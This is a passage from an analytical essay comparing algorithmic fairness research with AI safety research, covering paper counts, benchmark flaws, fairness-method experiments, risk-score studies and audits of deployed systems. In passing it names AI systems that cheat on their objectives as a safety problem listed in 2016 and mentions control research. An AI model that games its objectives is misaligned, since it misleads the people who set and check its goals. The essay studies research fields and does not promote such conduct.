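Other counts show different trends even for the same years. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* lists research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Its compilers found that the number of technical works fell between 2019 and 2020, whereas the conference count rose from nine to 26. The two counts cover different things, and the fall may also be partly an artefact of the compilers' limited time to search.

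One of the database's compilers explained the difference after a reader suggested adding papers by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. The compiler thought the papers were good but probably did not belong, because people would have written them even if nobody had been worried about transformative AI. This criterion directly addresses the founders' aim, but it is hard for anyone else to apply because it depends on a guess about a hypothetical world.

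By contrast, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, counts fairness research as AI safety research. Its definition, given in *How we define AI safety tools*, covers research on making AI systems do their intended job with minimal side effects in real conditions. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* accordingly lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the notable clusters of safety research. On that definition, fairness is part of AI safety rather than a precedent for it. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the largest producers of safety articles, whereas the training programme MATS, the Montreal institute Mila and Google DeepMind led the most papers in the conference classification.

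*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) counts papers on safety and on ethics, a field in which fairness is central, by the same method, so the two can be compared. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, and had a language model check the papers that matched. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 used only safety keywords, 2,959 used only ethics keywords, and 609 used both.

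The two fields have nearly equal totals, but their papers came from different mixes of conferences. Two of the twelve conferences, FAccT and the AI, Ethics, and Society conference (AIES), specialise in ethics. They contributed 1,473 papers to the collection before filtering, enough to account for up to half of the ethics total. The nearest equivalent for safety, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, contributed 130, so most safety papers must have come from the general machine learning and language conferences.

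Critics of fairness metrics could publish at FAccT, the field's own conference, but AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it. Many of its debates take place on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Transformer describes the Forum as the more selective of the two, because new members have to earn the trust of existing ones and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Reviewers of a safety paper at ICML may therefore never have seen the arguments that led to it.

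### Two literatures with few shared authors

Roytburg and Miller also examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their set. They report that 83.1% of collaborations join people in the same category. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% are with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. Randomly relabelling the authors rarely produced figures this high. The overall figure is higher than either field's, probably because of how it treats a third category. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both lists.

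That complicates the picture of a schism, because these people have at least heard of the other field. Many of them may have had only slight contact with it, though, since a single keyword from the other list is enough to make a paper mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few people, but their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields and found that 88.1% ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of the concentration is what any network with a few prolific authors would have. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling, which is a real but fairly modest gap.

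Co-authorship doesn't show whether researchers read each other's work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the subjects of 1,770 ethics papers with those of 1,780 safety papers. Ethics research dealt more with injustice and existing harms, while safety research mostly tried to anticipate risks from more capable systems. Both were concerned with transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. The choice of sources probably exaggerates the contrast. All the ethics papers came from FAccT and AIES, while most of the safety papers came from the websites of 35 organisations and from individual researchers. A formal paper on fairness at NeurIPS would have been left out unless one of those organisations had listed it.

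Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two fields work on the problems they share. They warn against dividing the work so that one field handles fairness, the other handles alignment, and nobody asks how the two interact. Safety researchers could then easily repeat a mistake that fairness researchers have already described in print.

### What the fairness papers studied

Counts of fairness papers, like counts of safety papers, do not measure whether the research addresses the problems that motivate it. In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language processing. They found that the papers' reasons for studying bias were often vague or inconsistent, and that the proposed measurements often did not match those reasons. A hypothetical paper might cite women losing job offers as its motivation, then measure whether a model associates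 "nurse" with "she". Weakening that association would not show that any woman was more likely to get a job.

This happened before safety research took off, and it concerned one branch of the field. It is still some of the best evidence for the warning, because Blodgett and colleagues compared what researchers said they cared about with what they measured.

Few papers in the wider discipline explained their social purpose either. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane et al., 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML. Only 15% explained how the work related to a social need, and 1% discussed how it might do harm. The papers dated from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, so they reflect the culture that fairness research joined. In *How is the Socio-Demographic Background of Researchers in AI & ML Related to the Values reflected in their Research?* (2025), Nauta,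 Karimi and Jaramillo investigated whether researchers' backgrounds affect the values in such papers.

Researchers' backgrounds may also affect fairness metrics. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues analysed 692 publications on AI bias and found that a few countries dominated the research. They object that people treat the resulting definitions and benchmarks as universal.

Fairness researchers at mainstream conferences still question their metrics, though. The 2024 edition of a long-running NeurIPS workshop series, *Algorithmic Fairness through the lens of Metrics and Evaluation*, set out to reconsider whether the usual metrics were suitable. That was eight years after the COMPAS dispute, which suggests that mainstream researchers can criticise a metric for years without agreeing on a replacement.

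### Why fairness attracted so many people

Narayanan offers an explanation, from memory and with what he calls a broad brush, of why the fairness movement focused on discrimination, which publication records cannot show. In his account, the movement's members shared a belief that technology should serve justice as well as profit. That belief could have led to many campaigns, and he thinks they 

chose to focus on discrimination because the subject offered something different to each group.

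The focus on discrimination gave engineers a well-defined problem and gave legal scholars new puzzles about how established laws apply to software. A campaign to reform hiring would have given those scholars less to do. Civil rights groups and scholars of inequality got renewed attention for old injustices, partly because bias is easier to measure in one central system than in thousands of scattered human decisions. Some people also hoped that experts could quietly settle questions of redistribution as technical matters when ordinary politics was stuck. Narayanan thinks this was an illusion, because somebody still had to decide how much disparity was acceptable, and people who disliked the answer would resist it.

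Companies adopted fairness because it threatened them less than demands for systemic reform did. They renamed it "AI ethics" or "responsible AI", and in that form they could often satisfy it with technical adjustments and voluntary procedures.

Narayanan's most important point is that the qualities that made fairness research popular also limited it. If he is right, better researchers could not have avoided the problem, because a broader and more political subject would have recruited fewer people. His explanation is plausible but almost impossible to check, since nobody surveyed engineers in 2014 about what they would otherwise have worked on. He was also explaining a disappointing outcome, and people tend to find reasons why such outcomes were inevitable.

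AI safety has only some of these attractions. Interpretability gives engineers well-defined problems, and companies certainly find alignment research less threatening than a demand to stop building more powerful models. But legal scholars have no large body of settled law about deceptive AI to apply.

### How the word "safety" grew

In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger writes that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an effort to make their concern legitimate by grouping it with ordinary problems, such as self-driving cars that crash. One of his examples is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei and others, which listed practical problems such as unintended side effects and systems that cheat on their objectives.

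The plan partly worked, and people with no interest in extinction risk began to call themselves safety researchers. When Krueger became a founding research director at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, the other research director, Yarin Gal, called himself a safety researcher but did not describe his work as existential safety. Others had popularised the term "existential safety" to undo the dilution of "safety", which had seemed useful a few years before.

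The meaning of "alignment" also changed. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger called it the term more specific to extinction. More recently, a researcher told Krueger that he only did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". Counts of papers by keyword over this period therefore rely on words whose meanings changed.

Krueger's account of why machine learning researchers became interested in alignment is also relevant to the fourth claim. He says they were drawn in because language models such as GPT-3 had abilities that were hard to bring out, and alignment methods made the models do what users wanted. Curiosity and fear of extinction were not the reason, in his view. He recalls that for a while students wanted to study alignment and their professors told them it was a waste of time. Then nearly everyone accepted that there was an alignment problem, though they usually added that it was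 not an existential one.

So far Krueger's account fits the warning exactly. But he adds that from 2021, AI professors and other researchers who had been in the field at least as long as he had started coming to him with serious worries about human extinction. He was one of the people they would naturally approach, so he can't say how common this was, and he doesn't say whether any of them had first taken up alignment for practical reasons. Still, his account suggests that established researchers can come to share the founders' concern late in their careers, a possibility that both the warning and the publication counts leave out.

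### The charge that alignment sped up AI

Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind before joining OpenAI in 2021, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers helped the three leading AI companies build more capable systems, until the term "alignment research" lost most of its meaning. He mostly blames insiders with a long-standing interest in safety. If he is right, the fourth claim of the warning is wrong about who was responsible.

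Much of his case concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's preferences. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike had each proposed ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and they justified RLHF as a first step. OpenAI researchers applied it to language models in a series of papers that led to InstructGPT. OpenAI then reported that its raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, and a rough measure of its size) to those of a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. This was progress on making a model do what people asked, and also a very large improvement in the product.

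The next step was WebGPT, which could search the internet. Ngo remembers John Schulman, who led the project, presenting it as alignment work because a model that can look things up should be more honest. A former member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as WebGPT without the web. Meanwhile, Irving had moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and then led a project to train a model with human feedback. In its first paper, Anthropic set out to create a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, which meant building a more useful assistant to have something to align.

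The researchers justified this by arguing that if they held back one ingredient of AI progress, an "overhang" would build up and capabilities would jump when somebody later used it. Gradual progress now would therefore be safer. Ngo complains that people in the safety community applied this argument to whatever they already wanted to speed up, whether money, algorithms or public awareness, each time assuming that some other ingredient would remain scarce. If they all succeed, no scarce ingredient will be left to slow progress later.

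According to Ngo, Christiano has replied that RLHF was not very important to ChatGPT, and that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also thinks that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with more abrupt change afterwards. Ngo answers the first point with the InstructGPT comparison. That result suggests that human feedback helped a great deal, but it can't show that other companies, which had strong commercial reasons to look for an equally good method, would have taken long to find one.

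Ngo's account is strongest on the sequence of projects, which outsiders can largely check against published papers. It is weaker on motives. He accuses people, including himself, of rationalising. He says that he joined OpenAI partly for its prestige, and that he once voted down a forum post criticising the alignment community's attitude to AI companies because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. These admissions make him more believable about his own motives, but he has no direct knowledge of other people's. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He is confident of the narrower claim that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power.

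### The case for metrics

Some safety researchers wanted the kind of uptake that worries Narayanan. They argue that machine learning advances through well-defined measures of success. Once researchers have a benchmark, they can compare very different methods, notice small improvements and build on them. Human judgement is slower, costs more and varies from one judge to the next. On this view, a safety researcher can help a neglected problem most by defining a good metric, because a large and competitive field will then start working on the problem.

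They point to computer vision. In the 1980s many able people treated it as applied mathematics and failed to get computers to recognise objects. Rapid progress came later, with large collections of labelled images and the methods that researchers tested on them. This history is as much an argument against elegant theory as it is for metrics, and it would also count against some of the formal work on fairness.

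They also answer the complaint that most conference papers soon become useless. New techniques regularly replace old ones in machine learning, but data sets and trained researchers remain useful. If more people had worked on safety in 2009, their methods would probably be obsolete, but many more professors would have been able to supervise students in 2022. By this standard, the 999 papers of 2026 could be valuable even if nobody uses their results.

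ImageNet, the best-known benchmark in computer vision, tests whether a program can name what is in a picture. Researchers found that programs that did better on ImageNet also did better on many other tasks, such as tracing the outline of an object, so they had evidence that the benchmark measured a broader ability. Neither fairness nor safety researchers can take such evidence for granted. Fairness metrics were just as objective and just as easy to compare, but few people checked whether better scores meant that people were treated better. The argument for metrics explains why many researchers will work on improving a score, but showing that the score is worth improving takes separate evidence.

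The people who make this case do not defend everything Ngo attacks. They criticise researchers who spend years advancing capabilities in the hope of benefiting safety later, because the field is too unpredictable for such plans.

### Who pays for the improvement

The accounts of Ngo and Narayanan point to a large difference between the two fields, which is that alignment training often improves what a company sells. A small model that people prefer to one more than a hundred times its size is cheaper to run and easier to use, so a company would want it even if nobody worried about extinction.

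The protections Narayanan cares about most are usually ones that make a product worse for the buyer. An agency buys an automated system largely to save on staff, and much of that saving disappears if everyone who loses a benefit can have a person explain and reconsider the decision. Narayanan describes how vendors repeatedly promise full automation and then, after a mistake, point to small print requiring a human to make every final decision.

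Fairness work could also benefit companies financially, by helping them avoid lawsuits or earn certificates that reassure customers. Chatbots gave them another reason to care, because few companies want their product to insult people. Krueger says that racial and gender bias were major targets of the first safety work on language models, and Ngo notes that an early Anthropic paper on harmlessness took many of its examples from the same area. Ngo thinks this amounted to ideological control. Krueger is more concerned that it allowed the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry to dismiss worries about unemployment or extinction as "wokeness". Part of the fairness agenda thus entered the AI companies as safety work, so the histories of fairness and AI safety partly overlap.

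Some safety research brings a company little short-term gain, such as outside evaluations that can delay a launch or control systems that make its agents slower. This may help explain why the conference count includes 457 papers on alignment training and only nine on control, but interpretability is the largest topic of all, and its commercial value is much less obvious. Transformer reports that Hendrycks considers the enthusiasm for one branch of interpretability misguided and attributes that enthusiasm to Anthropic's leadership and to grantmakers. In 2024, interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe offered more mundane explanations, including free pizza, students' need for advisers and funders' need for people to fund.

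If commercial value matters as much as Ngo's history suggests, safety research risks a different failure from the one Narayanan describes. Fairness campaigners struggled to get companies to pay for anything beyond an audit or a technical fix. Safety researchers may find companies eager to pay for their work, but then struggle to tell whether it has made the system less dangerous or only more useful. The experience of fairness is most relevant to safety measures that require a company to give something up, such as human review, outside inspection and delayed releases.

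## Experiments on fairness methods and on the people who use the scores

In 2016 Moritz Hardt and two co-authors published a simple way to equalise a model's error rates across groups, and hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it. Anyone with the data can calculate error-rate parity, so an experiment, unlike a count of papers, can establish whether the newer methods worked any better.

Methods for meeting a fairness metric belong to three families. Imagine a bank whose model too often turns down Black applicants who would have repaid a loan:

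- Preprocessing changes the data. The bank might strip out the correlation between race and the other answers on the application form, then train a model in the ordinary way.
- Inprocessing changes the training, so that unequal errors count against a model as well as wrong predictions.
- Postprocessing changes the outputs. The bank keeps its model and gives each group its own cutoff, perhaps approving White applicants who score above 0.60 and Black applicants who score above 0.52.

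Postprocessing, the 2016 method, usually takes a few seconds, and many researchers assumed that such a simple adjustment must lose more accuracy than necessary.

### Comparing the methods on equal terms

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested that assumption. Cruz and Hardt thought two mistakes had distorted earlier comparisons. Researchers usually applied postprocessing until the error rates were exactly equal, which can mean deciding some cases at random, while the newer methods kept more accuracy by leaving a small gap. Researchers also started from different models, so a new method could look better just because it was built on a better one.

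Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote software that adjusts the cutoffs to leave a gap of any chosen size. To deal with the differences between models, they introduced a step called unprocessing, which takes a model trained to be fair and resets its cutoffs for accuracy alone. Some invented numbers show how this works:

| | Accuracy | Largest gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, as built | 82% | 20 points |
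| Fairness-trained model, as built | 79% | 5 points |
| Fairness-trained model, cutoffs reset for accuracy | 81% | 18 points |
| Ordinary model, cutoffs reset to leave a smaller gap | 80% | 5 points |

Neither model is clearly better as built, since the ordinary model is more accurate but the fairness-trained model has a smaller gap between groups. Comparing them with cutoffs chosen for accuracy shows that the ordinary model has slightly better scores. The bank would do best to use the ordinary model and adjust its cutoffs, because it would then have the same gap as the fairness-trained model and be right more often.

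Cruz and Hardt tested four standard kinds of model, alone and with five fairness methods, which made 20 combinations. They trained 50 versions of each combination, with randomly chosen settings, on each of 11 tasks, or 11,000 models in all. Ten tasks used American census data to predict such things as whether someone earns over $50,000 or has a job, and the last used a survey of medical care. For each task, they picked the model with the most accurate scores, ignoring fairness, and adjusted its cutoffs to leave gaps of every size. On fresh data, this model matched or beat all the others at every size of gap, within the margin of statistical error.

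*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) tested fairness methods on the same income data two years before Cruz and Hardt's larger test. With no adjustment, a national model was 81.7% accurate, and the share of people it classified as high earners was 17.7 percentage points higher for White people than for Black people. A well-known preprocessing method from 2013 lowered accuracy to 78.7% and narrowed the gap only to 16.6 points. Separate cutoffs lowered accuracy to 79.2% and almost eliminated the gap. Ding and colleagues conjectured that no method would beat separate cutoffs on their data.

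They had a theoretical reason to expect this. The 2016 paper had proved that if a model's scores are close to the best predictions the data allow, adjusting the cutoffs is close to the best way to achieve error-rate parity. Other researchers had constructed exceptions, but none appeared among the 11,000 models.

Hardt had a stake in the result because he co-invented the winning method. Cruz had the opposite stake, having helped create one of the inprocessing methods that failed to beat it. They published their code and the results for every model, so sceptics can check the work. A more serious limitation is that they could only test methods with usable public software, which most of the proposed methods lack. On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with one of the newer methods, and the experiment then adjusted that model's cutoffs like any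 other. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing may be one reason some fairness methods improved accuracy, since the slowest took ten to a hundred times as long to train as an ordinary model.

An organisation might still have a good reason to choose a technically inferior method. To use separate cutoffs, it must know each applicant's race and openly apply different standards. In American hiring, that would look much like race-norming, which is illegal. A method that changes the data or the training can, in principle, produce one rule for everyone. Cruz and Hardt also tested only yes-or-no decisions based on tables of data, not images or text. Separate cutoffs would not work for a chatbot that writes job references, because it has no cutoff to adjust.

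Even so, this failure is more basic than the one the warning's second claim describes. Under that claim, scores improve while outcomes do not, but here years of work on more elaborate methods had barely improved the scores. The failure also weakens the argument that a clear metric lets a field notice small improvements and build on them. Fairness researchers had a clear metric, and many of them still mistook a better starting model or a more lenient target for progress. On the other hand, Cruz and Hardt could find the mistake because the field had a metric, and nobody could run a similar check on seven years of essays about justice.

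### Three old data sets

Comparisons between methods also depend on the data, and fairness researchers often used the same few data sets. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) examined 558 articles presented between 2014 and mid-2021 at seven major conferences and a series of workshops, and documented 226 data sets. More than 100 of these were each used in only one article, while 118 articles used a census extract called Adult, 81 used COMPAS, and 35 used a set of loan records called German Credit.

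German Credit is the easiest dataset to criticise. It describes 1,000 borrowers from 1973 to 1975, and because of coding mistakes nobody can reliably tell which of them were women. Fabris and colleagues list recent papers that used it to test fairness between the sexes, even though a method could pass such a test without anyone knowing how it treated women.

Adult has a less obvious problem, which is its income threshold. The data come from a 1994 survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Ding and colleagues traced the original records and found that this threshold was unusually high, at the 76th percentile of incomes overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A program that answered "no" for every woman would therefore have been right about 89% of the time. A standard model was 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate for women, although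 models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups.

The choice of $50,000 also made fairness seem to require little loss of accuracy. When Ding and colleagues lowered the threshold to around $25,000, near the median income, the methods they tried lost much more accuracy when equalising the groups. More than 300 papers on fairness had used the Adult dataset by then, and many of their conclusions about how much accuracy is lost may have depended on a round number chosen in the 1990s for another purpose.

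Results also vary by place. Ding and colleagues applied separate cutoffs to income predictions in each American state, aiming for equal selection rates. Accuracy fell by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. A model that met the criterion in the state where they trained it often missed it in other states, an example of the portability trap. Time made less difference, since a model that met the criterion on 2014 data still met it in 2018.

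Whether there is any unfairness to correct can depend on how many groups are compared. When Cruz and Hardt compared only Black and White people instead of four racial groups, models with no fairness adjustment had gaps of less than one percentage point on two of the five census tasks, so almost any method would have looked successful on those two.

COMPAS has problems that more careful statistics can't remove. *It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, points out that the data use arrests as a proxy for crime and include arrests made after a defendant's case had closed, although the scores were meant to inform decisions before trial. The questionnaire also asks whether there is much crime in the defendant's neighbourhood, which invites people to answer from racial stereotypes. Finally, a model gets the same number for any two defendants with three past arrests. But Sandra Mayson,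 a former public defender in New Orleans whom the paper quotes, learned little from that number when the defendant was a Black man, because in her experience police arrested Black men all the time for trivial things. She learned a great deal from it when the defendant was a White man.

Bao and colleagues cite research showing that when errors like these mislabel outcomes more often in one group than another, enforcing fairness on those labels can make a model both less accurate and less fair, judged by what people actually did. Researchers can try to model the errors, but they need the true outcomes to do so, and arrest records do not contain them.

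Researchers knew about many of these faults and used the data anyway. *Beyond Incompatibility*, a 2022 study of trade-offs between fairness criteria, accepts the objections of Bao and colleagues but still reports results on COMPAS so that readers can compare them with earlier work. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) adds newer census tasks but includes all three old data sets because they are arguably the community's standard benchmark. Each decision is reasonable, since results are hard to publish or assess without a comparison, but together such decisions keep a faulty benchmark in use long after people have explained its faults.

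Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS and German Credit because of these faults, so their main finding does not depend on those data sets. But the data sets they used instead are artificial too. One census task is to predict whether a person's journey to work takes more than 20 minutes, which officials do not use to make decisions about people. Ding and colleagues say they designed the data sets to compare methods, not to study inequality itself.

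### What equal treatment cost in four public programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, worked much closer to real decisions. Three of their four cases came from projects with government agencies that had too little money to help everyone:

- Johnson County, Kansas, could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of going back to jail.
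- San Jose, California, could not inspect all 4,500 of its apartment buildings and similar properties every year.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out.

The fourth case used public data from a crowdfunding site for schools. The agencies helped decide what to predict and which groups to compare.

Rodolfa and colleagues measured what share of the people in need each programme would reach. Without adjustment, the share in Kansas was 40% to 100% higher for White people than for Black people. The researchers then chose separate cutoffs for each group using older records and applied them to later ones, as an agency would have to do. This made the two shares nearly equal. In all four cases, the proportion of selected people (or buildings, or school projects) that were actually at risk changed by no more than one percentage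 point, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

One likely reason is that the adjustment only affects cases near the cutoff. Suppose a county has a list of 500 people and replaces 60 of them, who each have a 40% chance of returning to jail, with 60 people from another group who each have a 37% chance. On average, the list then includes about two fewer people who would have returned to jail, a loss of less than half a percentage point. Rodolfa and colleagues also used a milder criterion, requiring only that each programme reach the same share of people in need in each group. Ding and colleagues, who found that separate cutoffs lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, required equal selection rates whatever people's outcomes.

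This is good evidence for fairness methods, especially the simplest one. An agency can't easily refuse to adjust its cutoffs by saying this would waste its budget. But a percentage point can matter. In El Salvador, it could mean 100 places going to students who would have stayed in school anyway. The study also concerns whom a programme would select. Whether outreach then keeps those people out of jail depends on the quality of the help.

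### People between the score and the decision

In these programmes, being on the list largely determines who is offered help, but in a courtroom a judge still has to decide what to do with the score. Leaving the judge out of the analysis is the framing trap, and two experiments suggest how much this can matter.

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, built a risk tool from the records of 47,141 American defendants released before trial. The tool used age, type of offence and criminal history, but not race. They then asked 554 members of the public, recruited online, to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again if released. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants, which included race and gender. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw the tool's score for each defendant. Participants made 13,850 estimates in total.

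The scores helped. False positives fell from 17.7% to 14.8%, though the tool alone would have managed 10.1%. Participants' accuracy also improved by about the same proportion of what was possible for Black and White defendants. But they did not treat the scores in the same way. Green and Chen measured the influence of a score as

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

where r is the tool's score for a defendant, c is the average estimate from participants who did not see it, and t is the average from those who did. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it. When the score was lower than people's unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White ones, a difference of 25.9%.

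For example, people might rate a Black defendant and a White defendant both at 30% without help, while the tool rates both at 40%. With those influences, the final estimates would be 36.8% for the Black defendant and 35.4% for the White defendant. The difference is small and would change the result only for defendants near the line between release and detention, but a fairness guarantee for the tool would not cover it, because it comes from the people using the tool.

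Participants also went above the tool's score more often for Black defendants (30% of estimates) than for White defendants (22%). Race had no significant effect on these departures once Green and Chen controlled for other characteristics. Participants seem to have been reacting to things like prior arrests, which were more common among the Black defendants and which the tool had already counted. They also could not be relied on to notice a bad tool, since their opinions of its accuracy and fairness were unrelated to how accurate or fair it had been on the cases they saw.

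In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) then studied people's risk estimates separately from their decisions. A person can believe that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court and still favor release, because detention also does harm. In the experiment, 2,140 members of the public decided whether to detain defendants or approve government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk score made their estimates more accurate, but it also changed how willing they were to accept a given level of estimated risk. As a result, the racial disparity in detention rose by 1.9% and government aid fell by 8.3%.

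The loan result is the larger of the two, and a fairness metric might not detect it at all. If a score makes officials more cautious about everybody, poor families get fewer loans, but the gap between groups may stay the same. If a legislature had voted to fund those loans and then bought the score to improve predictions, the score would partly reverse the legislature's policy.

All these participants were lay people, and professionals may behave differently. Green and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges sentenced defendants in imaginary cases. A risk score made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one, so legal training may not prevent this kind of bias. *Better Together* (2025), by contrast, reports a child protection trial in which access to an algorithm's risk scores reduced racial disparities in harm among children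 with low scores. The trial compared cases in which the teams handling referrals could see the score with cases in which they could not. The effect of a score on inequality therefore seems to depend on who uses it and for what, and a developer can't calculate it in advance from the model.

Random assignment makes these findings persuasive, because the groups differed only in whether they saw a score. But the setting was artificial. Green and Chen paid their first group of participants up to eight cents for each good estimate, whereas a judge who releases the wrong person may be criticized in the press. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports an experiment that avoided this problem by giving a real judge the scores in randomly selected cases. Neither design can show what detained defendants would have done if released, so Green and Chen had to restrict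 their study to defendants whom judges had released.

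## Fairness metrics in deployed systems and in law

Hospitals and insurers in the United States use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give very sick people dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Outsiders can rarely study this software because companies keep the details secret. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the leading products by working with a large academic hospital that used it. They compared the software's scores with the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

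The hospital automatically put forward anyone in the top 3% of scores. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify. The software predicted how much each patient would cost over the next year, as a proxy for how much care they would need, and did not use race. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor and partly because of how doctors and Black patients interact. As a result, even accurate cost predictions understated how sick Black patients were compared with White patients.

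A fairness check against the software's own target, cost, would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, subsequent costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias only because they also had a measure of patients' health.

They then trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only what each one predicted:

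| Predicted target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share without any of the fairness methods that researchers had spent years developing. However, the selected patients accounted for less of the total spending, a drawback for a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. The study's better-known result, that the Black share would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. Because the simulation relied on illnesses recorded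 after the software made its predictions, it measures the size of the bias, not what a better model could achieve.

No lawsuit or regulator forced the manufacturer to act. The researchers contacted it after finishing their analysis, and it repeated the work on its own data on 3.7 million patients. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They planned to put an improved version into a future product. The fix kept most of the existing software, which probably made it easier to accept.

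This is strong evidence about who would qualify for help, but the study did not track whether a new score improved patients' health. The hospital also could not have relied on its doctors to correct the old score. The software prompted them to consider a much larger group of patients, and 19.2% of those who eventually enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illnesses would have given 26.9%.

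### Naming companies in public

Publicity played a larger part in improving facial analysis software. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries and classified each face by skin type. The products guessed wrong for about 6% to 12% of faces overall, but for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

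Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same test again for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding two companies that the first audit had not named. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | First audit | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit had improved. Amazon and Kairos, which were new to the audit, did about as badly as the other three had at the start, even though they had had months to read about the problem. This suggests that being named made a difference, but it isn't proof, since nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier and they may have improved from a worse start. The named companies also knew which test they had failed, so some of their improvement might not carry over to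 other photographs.

The metric worked here because it broke a flattering average down by group, but its scope was narrow. Software that guesses gender equally well for everyone can still be a poor idea, and a lower error rate does not address objections to police scanning faces in the street.

### Facebook's advertising settlement

Facebook changed its advertising system only after six years of pressure. In 2016 ProPublica reported that advertisers could use the site to discriminate, and Facebook promised to catch such advertisements. Facebook and its competitors later restricted how advertisers could choose an audience. But researchers then found that the delivery system itself could discriminate. In audits described in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), housing and job advertisements reached skewed audiences even when the advertiser had selected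 a balanced one.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) brought a complaint against the company, now called Meta, and referred it to the Justice Department. Meta settled in June 2022 and paid a penalty of $115,054, which the Justice Department noted was the legal maximum but which was negligible for a company of its size. More importantly, Meta had to build a system to reduce disparities in the delivery of housing advertisements. A court would supervise the system, the first such oversight in the company's history, and the Justice Department later announced that this would last until June 27, 2026. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica the settlement showed that eliminating algorithmic bias had always been "a question of will" rather than feasibility.

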